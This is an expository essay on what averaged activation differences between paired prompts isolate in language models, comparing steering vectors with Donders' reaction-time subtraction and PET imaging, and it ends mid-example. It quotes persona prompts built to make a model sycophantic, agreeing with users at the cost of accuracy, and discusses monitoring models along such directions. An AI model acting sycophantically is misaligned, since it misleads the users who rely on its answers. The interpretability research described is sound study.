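# What activation differences between paired prompts do and do not isolate in language models

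## How paired prompts yield a direction for a behaviour

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them many times to predict what comes next. These internal numbers are called activations. To study how a model handles a behaviour, such as flattering the user or refusing a request, researchers often write contrastive pairs, each made of two inputs meant to be alike except that only one shows or elicits the behaviour. They subtract the activations on the second input from those on the first and average the differences over many pairs. They use this average, called a direction, to monitor the model or alter its output. Many researchers also take it to be the model's own representation of the behaviour.

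Long before language models existed, psychologists and brain-imaging researchers similarly subtracted measurements taken during one task from those taken during another. Many came to doubt that the difference reflected only the process they wanted to study. Whether the same doubt applies to language models depends on what researchers record from the model and how they use it.

### What researchers record

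A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, which several of the studies below use, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Braun, 2025). Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, sets out the whole procedure.

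Inside each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then reworks the vector at each token position on its own. Neither replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, which Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write as

$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell)$$

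Here $h_\ell$ holds the vectors that enter layer $\ell$, MHA is multi-head attention, and MLP is the feed-forward network. The equations leave out a normalisation step. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position. A 100-token prompt produces 3,200 of them in Llama 2 7B Chat, so a researcher has to choose which to examine. Each layer adds to the same running total, so a single activation mixes whatever the model has computed about topic, grammar, truth, tone and prompt format. Because a behaviour can't be read directly from this mixture, researchers subtract one paired prompt's activation from the other's to remove the unrelated information.

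### From pairs to an average difference

Braun works through a real pair from a dataset on myopic reward, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. The question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week's wait. Option A is the hundred dollars and option B the ten. The positive input is this question followed by "Answer: (B", and the negative input is the same question followed by "Answer: (A". The two texts differ in a single letter, and in this question the letter stands for the impatient or the patient choice. (Over the whole dataset the impatient choice has to fall on A about as often as on B, or the letter itself ends up in the average.)

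The model processes each text once. Braun records the activation at the position of the letter, at layer 13, subtracts the negative activation from the positive one, and averages over 250 such pairs. The choice of layer goes back to Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, who tried every layer and found that directions from around layer 13 changed the 7B model's answers most. They give the formula for the difference of means:

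$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in D} \big[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \big]$$

$D$ is the dataset, $p$ is a question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the letters for the behaviour and its opposite, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$.

Braun notes that the mean of the paired differences equals the mean of all positive activations minus the mean of all negative ones. Shuffling which prompts are paired together would therefore give the same vector. Pairing matters when the prompts are written, because it puts the same questions on both sides, and whatever a question contributes equally to both means cancels out.

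A small model of the sum makes plain what drops out and what stays. Suppose that contributions simply add up. The positive activation for question $i$ is then $q_i + b + k + e_i^+$ and the negative one $q_i + e_i^-$, where $q_i$ comes from the question, $b$ from the behaviour, $k$ from anything else that regularly goes with the positive side, and the $e$ terms are noise. Averaged over $N$ pairs,

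$$v = b + k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(e_i^+ - e_i^-)$$

Using more pairs reduces the noise but leaves $k$ unchanged, because $k$ is a confound, something other than the target behaviour that differs systematically between the two sides. Panickssery and colleagues argue that hundreds of varied pairs encode the behaviour more precisely, and they are right about the noise. The question's contribution, $q_i$, cancels only if it is the same vector on both sides, and we cannot confirm this from the subtraction alone.

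In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) prove that the mean difference is the single vector that, when added to the negative activations, brings them closest to their positive partners. They measure closeness by the expected squared distance $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v \rVert^2$, and setting its derivative with respect to $v$ to zero gives $v = \mathbb{E}(h_+ - h_-)$. This vector is optimal for the given pairs, so if they contain a confound, the vector includes it too. Im and Li also note that the result depends on the quality of the dataset.

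### Four ways to build a direction

Activation Addition, the oldest of the methods in common use, needs only one pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes running a model on "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens, then subtracting the second set of activations from the first at a chosen layer. The difference is multiplied by a coefficient and added to the activations of a new prompt at that layer. Adding a multiple of a direction while the model runs is called steering. With the love vector added, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of love. In the older model GPT-2-XL, a wedding vector raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90%. With only one pair, there is no averaging to reduce incidental differences, so the vector includes every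 difference between the two inputs, even those unrelated to sentiment.

Contrastive Activation Addition, the method of Panickssery and colleagues, averages the activation differences over many multiple-choice pairs of the kind just described, instead of using a single pair. It adds the resulting direction at every token position after the user's prompt.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, start from the same kind of differences but combine them in another way. They usually apply principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which a cloud of points spreads out most, to the set of difference vectors, and they call the first component the reading vector. This axis can differ from the average shift. Im and Li note that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would have no spread and the first component would be undefined. For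 behaviours such as honesty, Zou and colleagues flip the sign of every second difference before the analysis, which turns the common shift itself into spread. Without this step, the same pairs can yield a quite different direction. Im and Li test a formula without the flip. On their pairs for corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people change it), steering with the mean difference produced the matching answer on 90% of held-out questions, compared with 68% for the principal component.

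Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, moving the contrast from the answer to the instructions. Izawa and colleagues describe a method that combines five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) with 20 questions each, giving 200 samples. One pair targets sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The positive prompt begins "You are a Sycophancy assistant", continues "Your primary goal is to please the user", and instructs the model to agree even when that makes its answer less accurate. The other begins "You are a helpful assistant" and continues "Prioritize accuracy and honesty in your responses", even where that means disagreeing. The model writes an answer under each prompt. Researchers average the activations over all tokens of each answer, then take the difference between the two group means.

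The multiple-choice pairs differed by only one letter, but here the model writes both answers, which can differ in length, vocabulary and content at nearly every token. Researchers also filter the answers. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) have a second model score each text from 0 to 100 for both the trait and coherence, and they keep only texts that score above a threshold. They tried eliciting an evil character from OLMo-3-7B, an openly released model, in three ways. With character descriptions, 72% of the pairs passed the filter, compared with 28% for short stories and 14% for dialogues. A direction built from the dialogues is therefore computed from a small and unusual part of what the model produced.

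### Detecting, changing, representing

Researchers make three claims for a direction, often in the same paragraph, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that the direction detects the behaviour. To test it, a researcher takes the dot product of the direction with new activations (multiply the matching numbers, then add up the products) and checks whether the score is higher when the behaviour is present. A linear probe scores activations in the same way, but its weights come from training a simple classifier on labelled activations rather than from subtraction. Researchers usually summarise how well the scores separate examples with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the behaviour scores higher than a randomly chosen example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is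 chance and 1 is perfect separation. Zou and colleagues report accuracy instead. Using their honesty vector, they could tell with over 90% accuracy whether the model in a held-out example had been instructed to be honest or dishonest.

Developers have taken up this use. In Anthropic's *assistant axis*, researchers map the characters that several openly released models can adopt and find that assistant-like behaviour goes with one direction. They monitor models' activity along it to check whether another character may have replaced the assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues mention that persona vectors are also used to monitor what fine-tuning does to a model and to filter unsafe examples out of training data.

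Steering tests a second claim, that the direction changes the behaviour. When Panickssery and colleagues added their corrigibility direction to Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer rose from 0.57 to 0.83. When they subtracted it, the probability fell to 0.45. The sycophancy direction had much less effect on the same kind of test. When they added it, the average probability of the sycophantic answer fell slightly instead of rising, from 0.63 to 0.60. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) call the difference of means the standard method. They built directions for 67 behaviours in each of three models, and between 47 and 52 of the directions in each model reliably changed the behaviour they were built for.

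A direction can classify held-out examples accurately yet have little effect on the model's output. Zou and colleagues compared several ways of extracting a direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a described situation is. The weights of a logistic regression, a standard linear probe, classified held-out scenarios most accurately, but strengthening or suppressing activity along them hardly changed what the model wrote.

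The third and strongest claim is that the direction *is* the model's representation of the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues write that by varying only the answer option, "we isolate the internal representation most related to the target behavior" and cancel confounding variables. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) goes further. It runs a model on 948 situations involving social pressure, each under three sycophantic personas and a neutral baseline. It then subtracts the baseline activation for the same situation, "canceling the shared situational component exactly", which would leave only the persona's shift. The cancellation is exact only if the situation contributes the same vector under a sycophantic persona as under a neutral one, which is an empirical question that the subtraction does not test.

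A direction can pass tests of both detection and steering without representing the intended behaviour. Suppose that the sycophantic side of every pair is also warmer in tone, and that the subtraction has picked up only the warmth. The resulting direction would still sort new examples well as long as warmth and sycophancy occurred together in them. Adding it to the model's activations would make the model warmer, and a warmer model might well agree with the user more. To establish that a direction represents sycophancy, a researcher has to show that it responds to sycophancy when the features that usually accompany it are absent, and that it does not respond to those features alone. There should also be some evidence that the model relies on the direction.

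Zou and colleagues propose removing the activity along the direction to see whether performance drops, then restoring it to see whether performance recovers. One of their utility directions, built from a difference between prompts, detected the concept well and steered the model well, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy. The model could evidently get what it needed for the task from outside that direction.

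Eliciting the same behaviour in different ways can also yield different directions. The usual measure for comparing directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Two random vectors of 4,096 numbers typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero, so a value of 0.5 shows a real relation, though the vectors are still 60 degrees apart. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the three evil directions they drew from descriptions, stories and dialogues had pairwise cosines below 0.5. Steering with each one raised the average evil score from about 2 out of 100 to between 15 and 21. Replacing the judging model barely changed the vectors (cosines of 0.93 or more for the same type of prompt), so the differences between the three come from how the researchers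 elicited the trait. It seems more likely that each vector captures part of something broader, plus part of its own format, than that the model has at least three separate representations of evil.

A model can also encode the same trait differently depending on its persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* finds this for traits such as assertiveness by extracting trait vectors again while a prompt holds the model in another persona.

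The third claim relies on a broader idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode the features people care about as directions. Braun distinguishes a weak version, that some features are approximately encoded this way, from a strong version, that all or nearly all are, and judges the strong version almost certainly false for models of this kind. There is a good deal of evidence for the weak version, but it leaves open whether a given behaviour has a direction and whether a given set of pairs yields it.

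To get from an average difference to the model's representation of a behaviour, a researcher needs five assumptions:

1. An added process leaves the others unchanged. When a prompt makes the model flatter the user, the model goes on handling the question itself just as it would have done without the flattery. Psychologists call this pure insertion.
2. Only the behaviour differs. Tone, length, topic, format and difficulty are the same on both sides of the pairs, or at least balance out over the dataset.
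3. The label names one process. Everything the researcher files under "sycophancy" or "refusal" comes about in the same way inside the model.
4. Wording does not matter. Other prompts for the same behaviour, written by someone else or in another format, would give the same direction.
5. A steering effect reveals content. If adding the direction produces more of the behaviour, then the behaviour is what the direction encodes.

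## The subtraction method from Donders to brain scanning

### Timing a thought

Researchers were already relying on pure insertion in the 1860s, when the Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders set out to time mental acts. In 1850, Hermann von Helmholtz had used subtraction to time nerve signals, which were too fast to observe directly. He stimulated a frog's nerve at two distances from the muscle and measured how long the muscle took to respond each time. The difference was the time the signal took to travel between the two points. He then tried the same method with people, touching their skin near the brain or far from it and asking them to signal with a hand as soon as they felt the touch.

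In *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868), Donders objected that the human version assumed the brain needs the same time wherever the touch falls. He wrote that someone who enters a room by one of two doors, does several things inside and leaves by a third will hardly take exactly as long in both cases.

His own method relied on much the same assumption. He counted twelve steps between a stimulus and a person's response, from the sense organ to the muscle, but could not time them separately. So he added a mental act to the sequence and measured how much longer the response took. In the earliest experiments, people received an electric shock on one foot and responded with the hand on that side. They took about a fifteenth of a second longer when they did not know which foot would be shocked. With red and white lights instead of shocks, the extra time averaged 0.154 seconds over five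 people.

These differences covered both telling the stimuli apart and choosing a response. To separate the two, Donders used three tasks with spoken syllables. A colleague called out a syllable and Donders answered, while an instrument traced both voices next to the vibrations of a tuning fork, which marked the time. In the simple reaction, he knew that "ki" was coming and repeated it. In the choice reaction, any of several syllables might come, and he repeated whichever he heard. In the task now known as go/no-go, any of them might come, but he repeated only "ki" and stayed silent for the others. He reasoned that his mouth could stay set for "ki" in this task, as in the simple one, so the task added only recognising the syllable.

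| Task | Average (ms) | Fastest (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple reaction | 201 | 170.5 |
| Go/no-go | 237 | 212.6 |
| Choice reaction | 284 | 237.5 |

Subtracting the simple reaction time from the go/no-go time gives the time for recognition, and subtracting the go/no-go time from the choice time gives the time for choosing. These differences are 36 and 47 milliseconds using the average times, and 42 and 25 using the fastest times. Donders averaged the two sets and got 39 milliseconds for recognition and about 36 for choice. The estimate for choice is unreliable because it falls by almost half when the fastest times are used instead of the averages. All 38 measurements came from Donders himself on a single evening. Many other people found the go/no-go task hard and spoke when they should have kept silent, and he threw out any series with even one such error.

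Donders's results with written vowels suggested that the shared steps did not stay the same between tasks. Written vowels added about twice as much time as spoken ones in the choice task, but hardly more in the go/no-go task. Donders explained that a person waiting for one particular letter can hold it in mind and check for a match, whereas a person who must answer every letter can't. If he was right, people recognise letters differently in the two tasks, so subtracting one time from the other leaves more than the time taken to choose, though he did not draw that conclusion.

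### The hypotheses behind the arithmetic

Sternberg (2001), in *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, spells out what a researcher has to believe before subtracting. There must be a theory of task 1, that process A carries it out, and a theory of task 2, that A and B carry it out together and that A is the same as in task 1, at least in duration. This sameness is pure insertion. The researcher also needs a combination rule, here that durations add. Writing $t_A$ and $t_B$ for the mean durations of the two processes and $\overline{RT}$ for a mean reaction time,

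$$\overline{RT}_1 = t_A, \qquad \overline{RT}_2 = t_A + t_B, \qquad t_B = \overline{RT}_2 - \overline{RT}_1$$

Suppose A takes $d$ milliseconds longer when B accompanies it. The subtraction then yields $t_B + d$, and we cannot separate $t_B$ from $d$ using the two averages alone. As Sternberg notes, researchers who used the method often tested neither pure insertion nor the addition rule. They assumed the task theories to get an estimate, so the estimate could not be evidence for those theories.

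In *Outlines of Psychology* (1893), the German psychologist Oswald Külpe proposed preparation as a concrete candidate for $d$. He wrote that the subtraction is valid only if the inserted act is the sole change, so preparation, sensation and movement must be identical in both tasks. He thought that preparation differed, because a person who knows exactly which stimulus is coming can prepare more precisely than a person who has to recognise which of several stimuli has come. The second person might react later even if recognition took no time. The recognition task took 30 to 50 milliseconds longer than the simple one, and Külpe saw no way to tell how much of this came from poorer preparation. He had reason to suspect that most of it did. Within the simple reaction, people who concentrated on the coming stimulus were slower than people who concentrated on the movement, and this difference was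 about twice as large as the one between the two tasks.

Külpe also doubted that choosing was a separate act that could be timed. He argued that with practice the stimulus calls up the right movement directly, much as a trained musician's fingers respond to a score, and that after the first few sessions nobody is choosing any more. He still recommended reaction experiments for studying how an action is put together, but he rejected inferring the duration of a named mental act from a difference in reaction times.

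The method lost favour partly because some of its results contradicted its assumptions. According to *Measuring the Speed of Mental Processing*, a teaching text from 2004, some later studies found that choice reactions were faster on average than the discrimination task, which can't happen if the choice task includes every step of the discrimination task and at least one more. The text attributes most of the problem to practice, because people become expert at almost any task they repeat, and an expert's time on one task is not comparable with a beginner's time on another. Many psychologists switched to the additive-factor method of *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), which keeps the task fixed and varies conditions within it.

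### From reaction times to blood flow

Brain scanning revived the subtraction method. Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to measure local blood flow, which rises where nerve cells are more active. A single image combines about 40 seconds of measurements (Roelofs, 2024, *The Discovery of Mind*). Since the whole brain is active all the time, an image of someone reading shows little about reading until the researcher subtracts an image of the same person doing something else.

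In *Positron emission tomographic studies of the cortical anatomy of single-word processing*, Petersen, Fox, Posner and colleagues (1988) designed a series of four tasks for this purpose. Volunteers first looked at a small fixation mark, then saw or heard nouns without responding, then said each noun aloud, and finally said a verb that went with it, such as "eat" for "cake". Each new task was meant to include everything in the previous one and add one kind of processing.

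| Subtraction | Meant to isolate | Where blood flow rose |
|---|---|---|
| Passive words − fixation | Taking in the word | Visual areas at the back of the brain for seen words; auditory areas, and a region where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, for heard words |
| Repeating − passive words | Planning and producing speech | Areas that control the mouth, and other areas involved in movement |
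| Verb − repeating | Working with the word's meaning | Lower left frontal cortex and the anterior cingulate, near the midline |

The researchers averaged the difference images over several people to make small changes easier to detect. They concluded that the brain has several parallel routes between the areas for sensing, sounding out, pronouncing and understanding words. Seeing words did not raise blood flow in the left-sided region where hearing words did, even when the volunteers then said them. This counted against an older view that a reader must first turn a written word into its sound.

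This was convincing partly because the simpler subtractions matched known anatomy, with seen words in visual cortex and speech in the mouth areas. The frontal increase in the verb task appeared whether the nouns were seen or heard, as expected if it was related to meaning. *Localization of cognitive operations in the human brain* (1988) combined the word-reading images with studies of patients with brain damage and of healthy people, and argued that the brain localises the mental operations cognitive theories describe. Each subtraction also showed a location in the brain, which a reaction-time difference such as 39 milliseconds cannot provide.

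The agreement on the lower rungs is weaker support for the top one than it looks. Nobody had an independent answer for the verb task as they did for seeing a word or moving the mouth. Finding a verb also takes more effort than repeating a noun, and it requires picking one response out of several, so the frontal increase could come from either. (Later studies of practice on this task made the reading in terms of meaning harder to defend.)

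Sternberg shows that the imaging version needs Donders's assumptions and some further ones. The shared processes and the brain activity that goes with them must stay the same across tasks. Each process also needs its own region, large enough for the scanner to pick out. A researcher hardly needs a combination rule to say that blood flow rose somewhere, but interpreting how much it rose requires the activity from different processes to add up, which researchers seldom tested or even discussed. A ladder of tasks can't test this by itself, because the differences between neighbouring tasks always sum to the difference between the bottom and the top, whether or not the underlying activity adds up.

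### The same subtraction in a language model

An activation difference follows the imaging procedure almost line by line.

| Brain imaging | Language model |
|---|---|
| Two tasks that should differ in one process | Two prompts that should differ in one behaviour |
| Blood flow at each location | A number in each dimension of the activation |
| Subtraction at every location | Subtraction in every dimension |
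| Average over people | Average over contrastive pairs |
| Difference image | Direction |
| "The area for word meaning" | "The sycophancy direction" |

The same hypotheses apply here. Process A is now the model's work on the question, process B is the flattery, and their contributions must be additive.

The assumption that contributions sum looks safer in a language model than in the brain. Sternberg points out that physics guarantees it for electrical potentials on the scalp, so researchers don't have to test it there. It also holds for the residual stream, which is a sum by construction. Pure insertion can still fail, because each layer computes its output from the running total. If an early layer adds something related to flattery, a later layer can respond by adding something different about the question.

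Neurologists know what patients lose when a particular place in the brain is damaged and which nerves lead to it. Researchers usually have no such knowledge about a single dimension of a model's activations, and a direction spreads over all the dimensions at once. Researchers who subtract activations therefore lack the check that made the 1988 PET images so persuasive, which was that simple contrasts showed activity in the expected places. They could instead test the procedure first on a property whose representation they had established by other means. A PET average also covers several brains, while a direction usually comes from many prompts given to one model, so it describes only that model.

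### Exact readings, exact repeats and direct changes

A researcher can read a language model's activations at every layer and token without measurement noise, because they are the numbers the model computes with. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen, which is a slow and indirect sign of what nerve cells do. Sternberg thinks the signal might even rise when a process drops out, because cells that inhibit others also raise it. Researchers do lose some detail about timing in language models when they average activations over every token of an answer, as they do for persona vectors.

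Exact measurements do not remove confounds, and they can make a result easier to over-interpret. In a brain scan, noise may hide a small difference between tasks, but nearly any change of wording measurably shifts a model's activations, so finding a difference between two prompts is not evidence for the behaviour. The pairs are also only a sample, so even perfect measurements on 250 of them can mislead about other pairs.

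Being able to repeat a trial exactly is a larger gain. Donders had to mix his tasks through the evening so that tiredness would affect them all equally, and no volunteer can do a first trial twice. A model with fixed weights does not change between separate runs, so the same prompt gives the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences. If the model is writing an answer, the researcher can fix the random choices as well. Fatigue, task order and practice during the experiment therefore cannot affect the results, so the 2004 text's explanation for the method's failure does not apply to these models.

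Külpe's objection still applies, because it concerned preparation *within* a trial. How much it matters depends on where the two prompts diverge. In the multiple-choice pairs of Panickssery and colleagues, only the final letter differs. Because attention cannot draw on later tokens, the model processes the question identically in both texts. But at the letter, where the researchers record the activation, the model may already be drawing on different parts of the question in each text.

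Paired persona prompts differ at the start. The model processes "You are a Sycophancy assistant" before the question, and attention can carry that instruction into the processing of every later token. This is close to what Külpe described, a change in preparation that may alter how the whole task is done. The direction would then include the altered handling of the question along with the flattery, and running the pair repeatedly would not separate them.

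The third advantage is that researchers can change a model's activations at will. Scanning can show that a task raises activity in a brain region, but not that the task depends on that region. Roelofs explains that showing this requires studying patients with brain damage or stimulating the brain directly. In a model, anyone with access to the weights can remove the activity along a direction and rerun the same prompt, as Zou and colleagues did with their utility direction. This tests whether the direction is necessary for an answer, but it does not establish what the direction represents, since a direction that partly represents warmth could also be necessary.

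Sternberg raises one more difficulty, which better measurement would not resolve. According to the task theories, the harder task consists of the easier one plus an extra process. But the scans would look the same if people did the harder task by a single different process that used one more region. Likewise, a model under a sycophantic prompt might answer the question as usual and add flattery, or it might produce the whole answer differently, for instance by working back from the user's stated opinion. Either would give an activation difference, and the average over pairs could be equally clean.

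## Pure insertion, or whether an added process leaves the others unchanged

To test whether a sycophantic prompt adds flattery to the model's usual processing or changes that processing, a researcher can set up a second contrast and check whether flattery makes the same difference there. Psychologists and brain-imaging researchers developed this test, and it applies to activations with little change.

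### What the assumption covers

Friston and Price, in *Modules and brain mapping* (2011), define pure insertion as adding a process to a task without altering the existing processes or setting off new ones. A sycophantic prompt could violate either condition. The instruction to agree might make the model check the user's claim less thoroughly, or it might set off a process that is part of neither answering nor flattering, such as comparing the user's opinion with the answer the model would otherwise give. Either change would be included in the activation difference.

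A looser version of the assumption is that separable mental processes exist and "to a first order" do not influence one another. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* gives this version as the basis of early brain imaging. Small changes are harmless under this version, so researchers have to find out how large the changes are.

Pure insertion is easy to mistake for the absence of confounds. Confounds get in when the researcher builds the pairs, whereas a failure of pure insertion arises inside the model and can happen even when the two prompts differ only in the behaviour. To see both in the earlier sum, let the question contribute $q_i$ on the negative side and $q_i + r_i$ on the positive side, where $r_i$ is whatever the behaviour changes in the handling of question $i$. Then

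$$v = b + k + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} r_i + \text{noise}$$

A researcher can shrink the confound $k$ by writing better-matched prompts. The average of the $r_i$ terms stays, because the behaviour itself causes it.

If agreeing with the user always weakens the model's fact-checking, weaker fact-checking could be counted as part of sycophancy. That is reasonable for detecting sycophancy, since anything that reliably comes with it helps. But it doesn't show that the subtraction has cancelled the model's work on the question and left only the flattery.

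Pure insertion also differs from the combination rule in Sternberg's account, which is the assumption that contributions add up. Either can hold without the other. For example, two mental processes might run in parallel without affecting each other, with a person responding when both have finished. If one takes 300 milliseconds and the other 200, the response takes 300 with or without the shorter process. Pure insertion holds, but because the durations do not add, subtraction gives the shorter process a duration of zero.

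Suppose each of two instructions adds 1 to the log-odds that a model agrees with the user, whether or not the other is present. If the odds start even, the first instruction raises the probability of agreement from 0.50 to 0.73, and adding the second raises it to 0.88. The second instruction seems weaker than the first (0.15 against 0.23) only because the researcher measured probability instead of log-odds.

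### A test with four tasks

Sternberg describes a test of pure insertion that needs four tasks, one for each combination of two processes being present or absent. The 1988 word-reading experiment would be an example if it also had a task in which participants thought of a verb without saying it.

| | Without speaking | Speaking |
|---|---|---|
| No search for a verb | Task 0: look at the noun | Task 1: say the noun |
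| Search for a verb | Task 2: think of a verb | Task 3: say a verb |

If speaking and searching leave each other alone, and if their contributions add, then speaking makes the same difference in both rows. With $A_n$ for the measurement from Task $n$,

$$A_3 - A_2 = A_1 - A_0$$

The left-hand side is the effect of speaking during a verb search, and the right-hand side is its effect without one. Each is a simple effect, the effect of one factor at a single level of another. Their average is the main effect of speaking. Any difference between them is an interaction, which Friston and Price call "a difference in a difference". This experiment has a factorial design because it includes every combination of its factors.

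According to Sternberg, Taylor saw in 1966 that Donders's method makes this prediction for mean reaction times, and tested it. A reaction time is one number, so four tasks give one test. Sternberg extends the prediction to brain scans, where the equation should hold at every location, so each location gives a test.

If the equation fails, either pure insertion or the addition rule is wrong, and the test alone doesn't show which. If the equation holds, the test is informative only about the processes the researcher varied. All four tasks include reading the noun, for example. If speaking slowed this reading by 20 milliseconds with or without a search, the delay would appear on both sides of the equation, which would still hold even though speaking had altered an existing process.

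To find such a change, a researcher has to vary the shared process. Sternberg notes that under pure insertion, a factor that influences only the shared process should affect the shorter and longer tasks equally. Printing the nouns faintly, for instance, should slow people by the same amount whether they look at the nouns or say them. For a language model, the researcher could make the questions harder and check whether that shifts the activations equally under sycophantic and neutral prompts. Sternberg also warns against claiming that an effect is constant just because the evidence against it is unconvincing. A small or noisy experiment will often miss an interaction.

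Without Task 2 there is no test at all. Sternberg notes that Posner and Raichle, who worked on the 1988 research, suggested one in 1995 for a ladder of tasks like Tasks 0, 1 and 3:

$$A_3 - A_0 = (A_1 - A_0) + (A_3 - A_1)$$

The steps on the right always sum to the difference on the left because $A_1$ cancels, so the equation would hold even if brain activity violated pure insertion everywhere.

### Recognising an object and finding its name

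In *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996), Friston and colleagues turned these doubts into a general case against subtraction. They argue that pure insertion assumes the components of a task do not interact, and that this is false of the way the brain carries out mental processes. Subtraction relies on this assumption but cannot test it, so they recommend factorial designs, which can. In these designs, the main effect describes what a component does independently of the others, and the interaction describes how one process changes in the presence of another.

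In one PET experiment, researchers independently varied whether people recognised an object and whether they retrieved the sound of a name. Recognising objects activated inferotemporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe. Retrieving a name did not on its own activate this region, but it strongly changed the region's response to objects. The researchers concluded that the region takes part in retrieving names when people name objects.

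A single subtraction in either context would have measured a simple effect accurately but misled a researcher about the role of inferotemporal cortex. Retrieving a name made no difference there when there was no object to recognise, so a researcher who ran only that comparison would have ruled the region out. If the researcher had instead run it only with an object present, they would have found a difference and might have labelled the region a store of names.

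Interactions could also explain results that researchers have reported as simple activations. Friston, in *Imaging neuroscience* (1998), imagines a visual region that responds more to words than to strings of made-up letters, which researchers therefore name the word-form area. The region might instead respond to any string of letters, but more strongly when the reader also retrieves a sound. If so, blocking the areas that handle sound would remove its preference for words. A "sycophancy direction" might likewise reflect how the model processes any opinion the user states, amplified by an instruction to please.

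Friston also allows the interaction to be described as a separate process that integrates seeing with retrieving a sound. If this process is included in the list of components, the existing components don't have to change when another is added. But the subtraction then includes both retrieval and integration, although it is usually labelled as retrieval alone.

An interaction can even reverse the sign of an effect. Friston reports a PET experiment in which people either repeated a letter they heard or produced a word beginning with it, at various rates. In part of the posterior temporal cortex, activity rose as people repeated letters faster and fell as they produced words faster. Speaking more often therefore has no single effect on this region, and averaging the two conditions would partly cancel the response in each.

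### What practice did to the verb task

The verb task supplied some of the most direct evidence against pure insertion. In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning* (Raichle, Fiez and colleagues, 1994), people saw a noun and either repeated it or said a suitable verb. At first, the anterior cingulate, the left prefrontal and posterior temporal cortex, and the right side of the cerebellum were more active during the verb task than during repetition. After less than 15 minutes of practice, activity in all these areas had fallen significantly, and it had risen in the sylvian-insular cortex, a strip folded into the side of each hemisphere, and in a visual area on the left.

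The insular change matters most here because people also use that region when they read a noun aloud. In *Cognitive Neuroscience and Single-Word Processing*, Sable (2016) recounts that reading nouns aloud activated the insular cortex on both sides, but finding a verb did so only after people had practised until it took less effort. So when the task was new, searching for a verb did not just add to the processes of reading aloud, because part of the activity that went with them disappeared. Sable describes Raichle's later explanation that people have one fairly automatic route from seeing a word to saying one, and another route, used for novel demands, that may suppress the automatic one.

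After practice, the circuitry for finding verbs was indistinguishable from that for repeating nouns. Subtracting one from the other would leave almost nothing, even though people were still saying verbs and not nouns. A new list of nouns reversed the changes, so they were due to familiarity with the particular words, not to the scanner or the passing of time.

These results weaken the claim that the frontal increase reflects work on word meaning, since people still gave suitable verbs without the increase. They do not refute the claim, because someone who has already answered "eat" to "cake" several times may recall the answer without searching for a meaning. Practice may therefore have removed the search as well as the effort. *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance* (1998) reports a similar shift, though between different regions, when people learned to trace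 a maze. It interprets the shift as one set of regions acting as scaffolding for unskilled performance, and another taking over as people store what the task requires.

In *Behind the scenes of functional brain imaging* (1998), Raichle defends subtraction despite such findings. He argues that imaging resolves the old dispute over pure insertion, because changes hidden inside a reaction time become visible in a scan. For example, a scan can show that an area active in a simple task is no longer active in a harder one. The reply is fair for the insular cortex, whose activity dropped. It is less convincing when a shared process becomes more active, because the extra activity looks just like that of a new process.

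The reply is even weaker for language models. Low blood flow in a brain area suggests that its cells are doing less, but a negative number in one dimension of an activation difference does not mean that anything has switched off. Researchers therefore cannot find the altered processes by looking for decreases, and need the four-way comparison.

### The same test on activations

In a language model, the two factors could be a behaviour and a prompt format, and the measurement could be the activation at one layer and token position. The numbers below are invented, and each activation has only two dimensions to keep the arithmetic simple. In $h_{10}$, the first index means the behaviour is present and the second means the prompt is in format 0.

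| | Format 0 | Format 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour absent | $h_{00} = (1, 0)$ | $h_{01} = (1, 4)$ |
| Behaviour present | $h_{10} = (3, 1)$ | $h_{11} = (2, 6)$ |
| Simple effect of behaviour | $(2, 1)$ | $(1, 2)$ |

The equation $h_{11} - h_{01} = h_{10} - h_{00}$ fails, because $(1, 2)$ is not $(2, 1)$. The two simple effects have a cosine of $4/5 = 0.8$, which puts them about 37 degrees apart. The main effect of the behaviour is their average, $(1.5, 1.5)$, and the interaction is

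$$h_{11} - h_{01} - h_{10} + h_{00} = (-1, 1)$$

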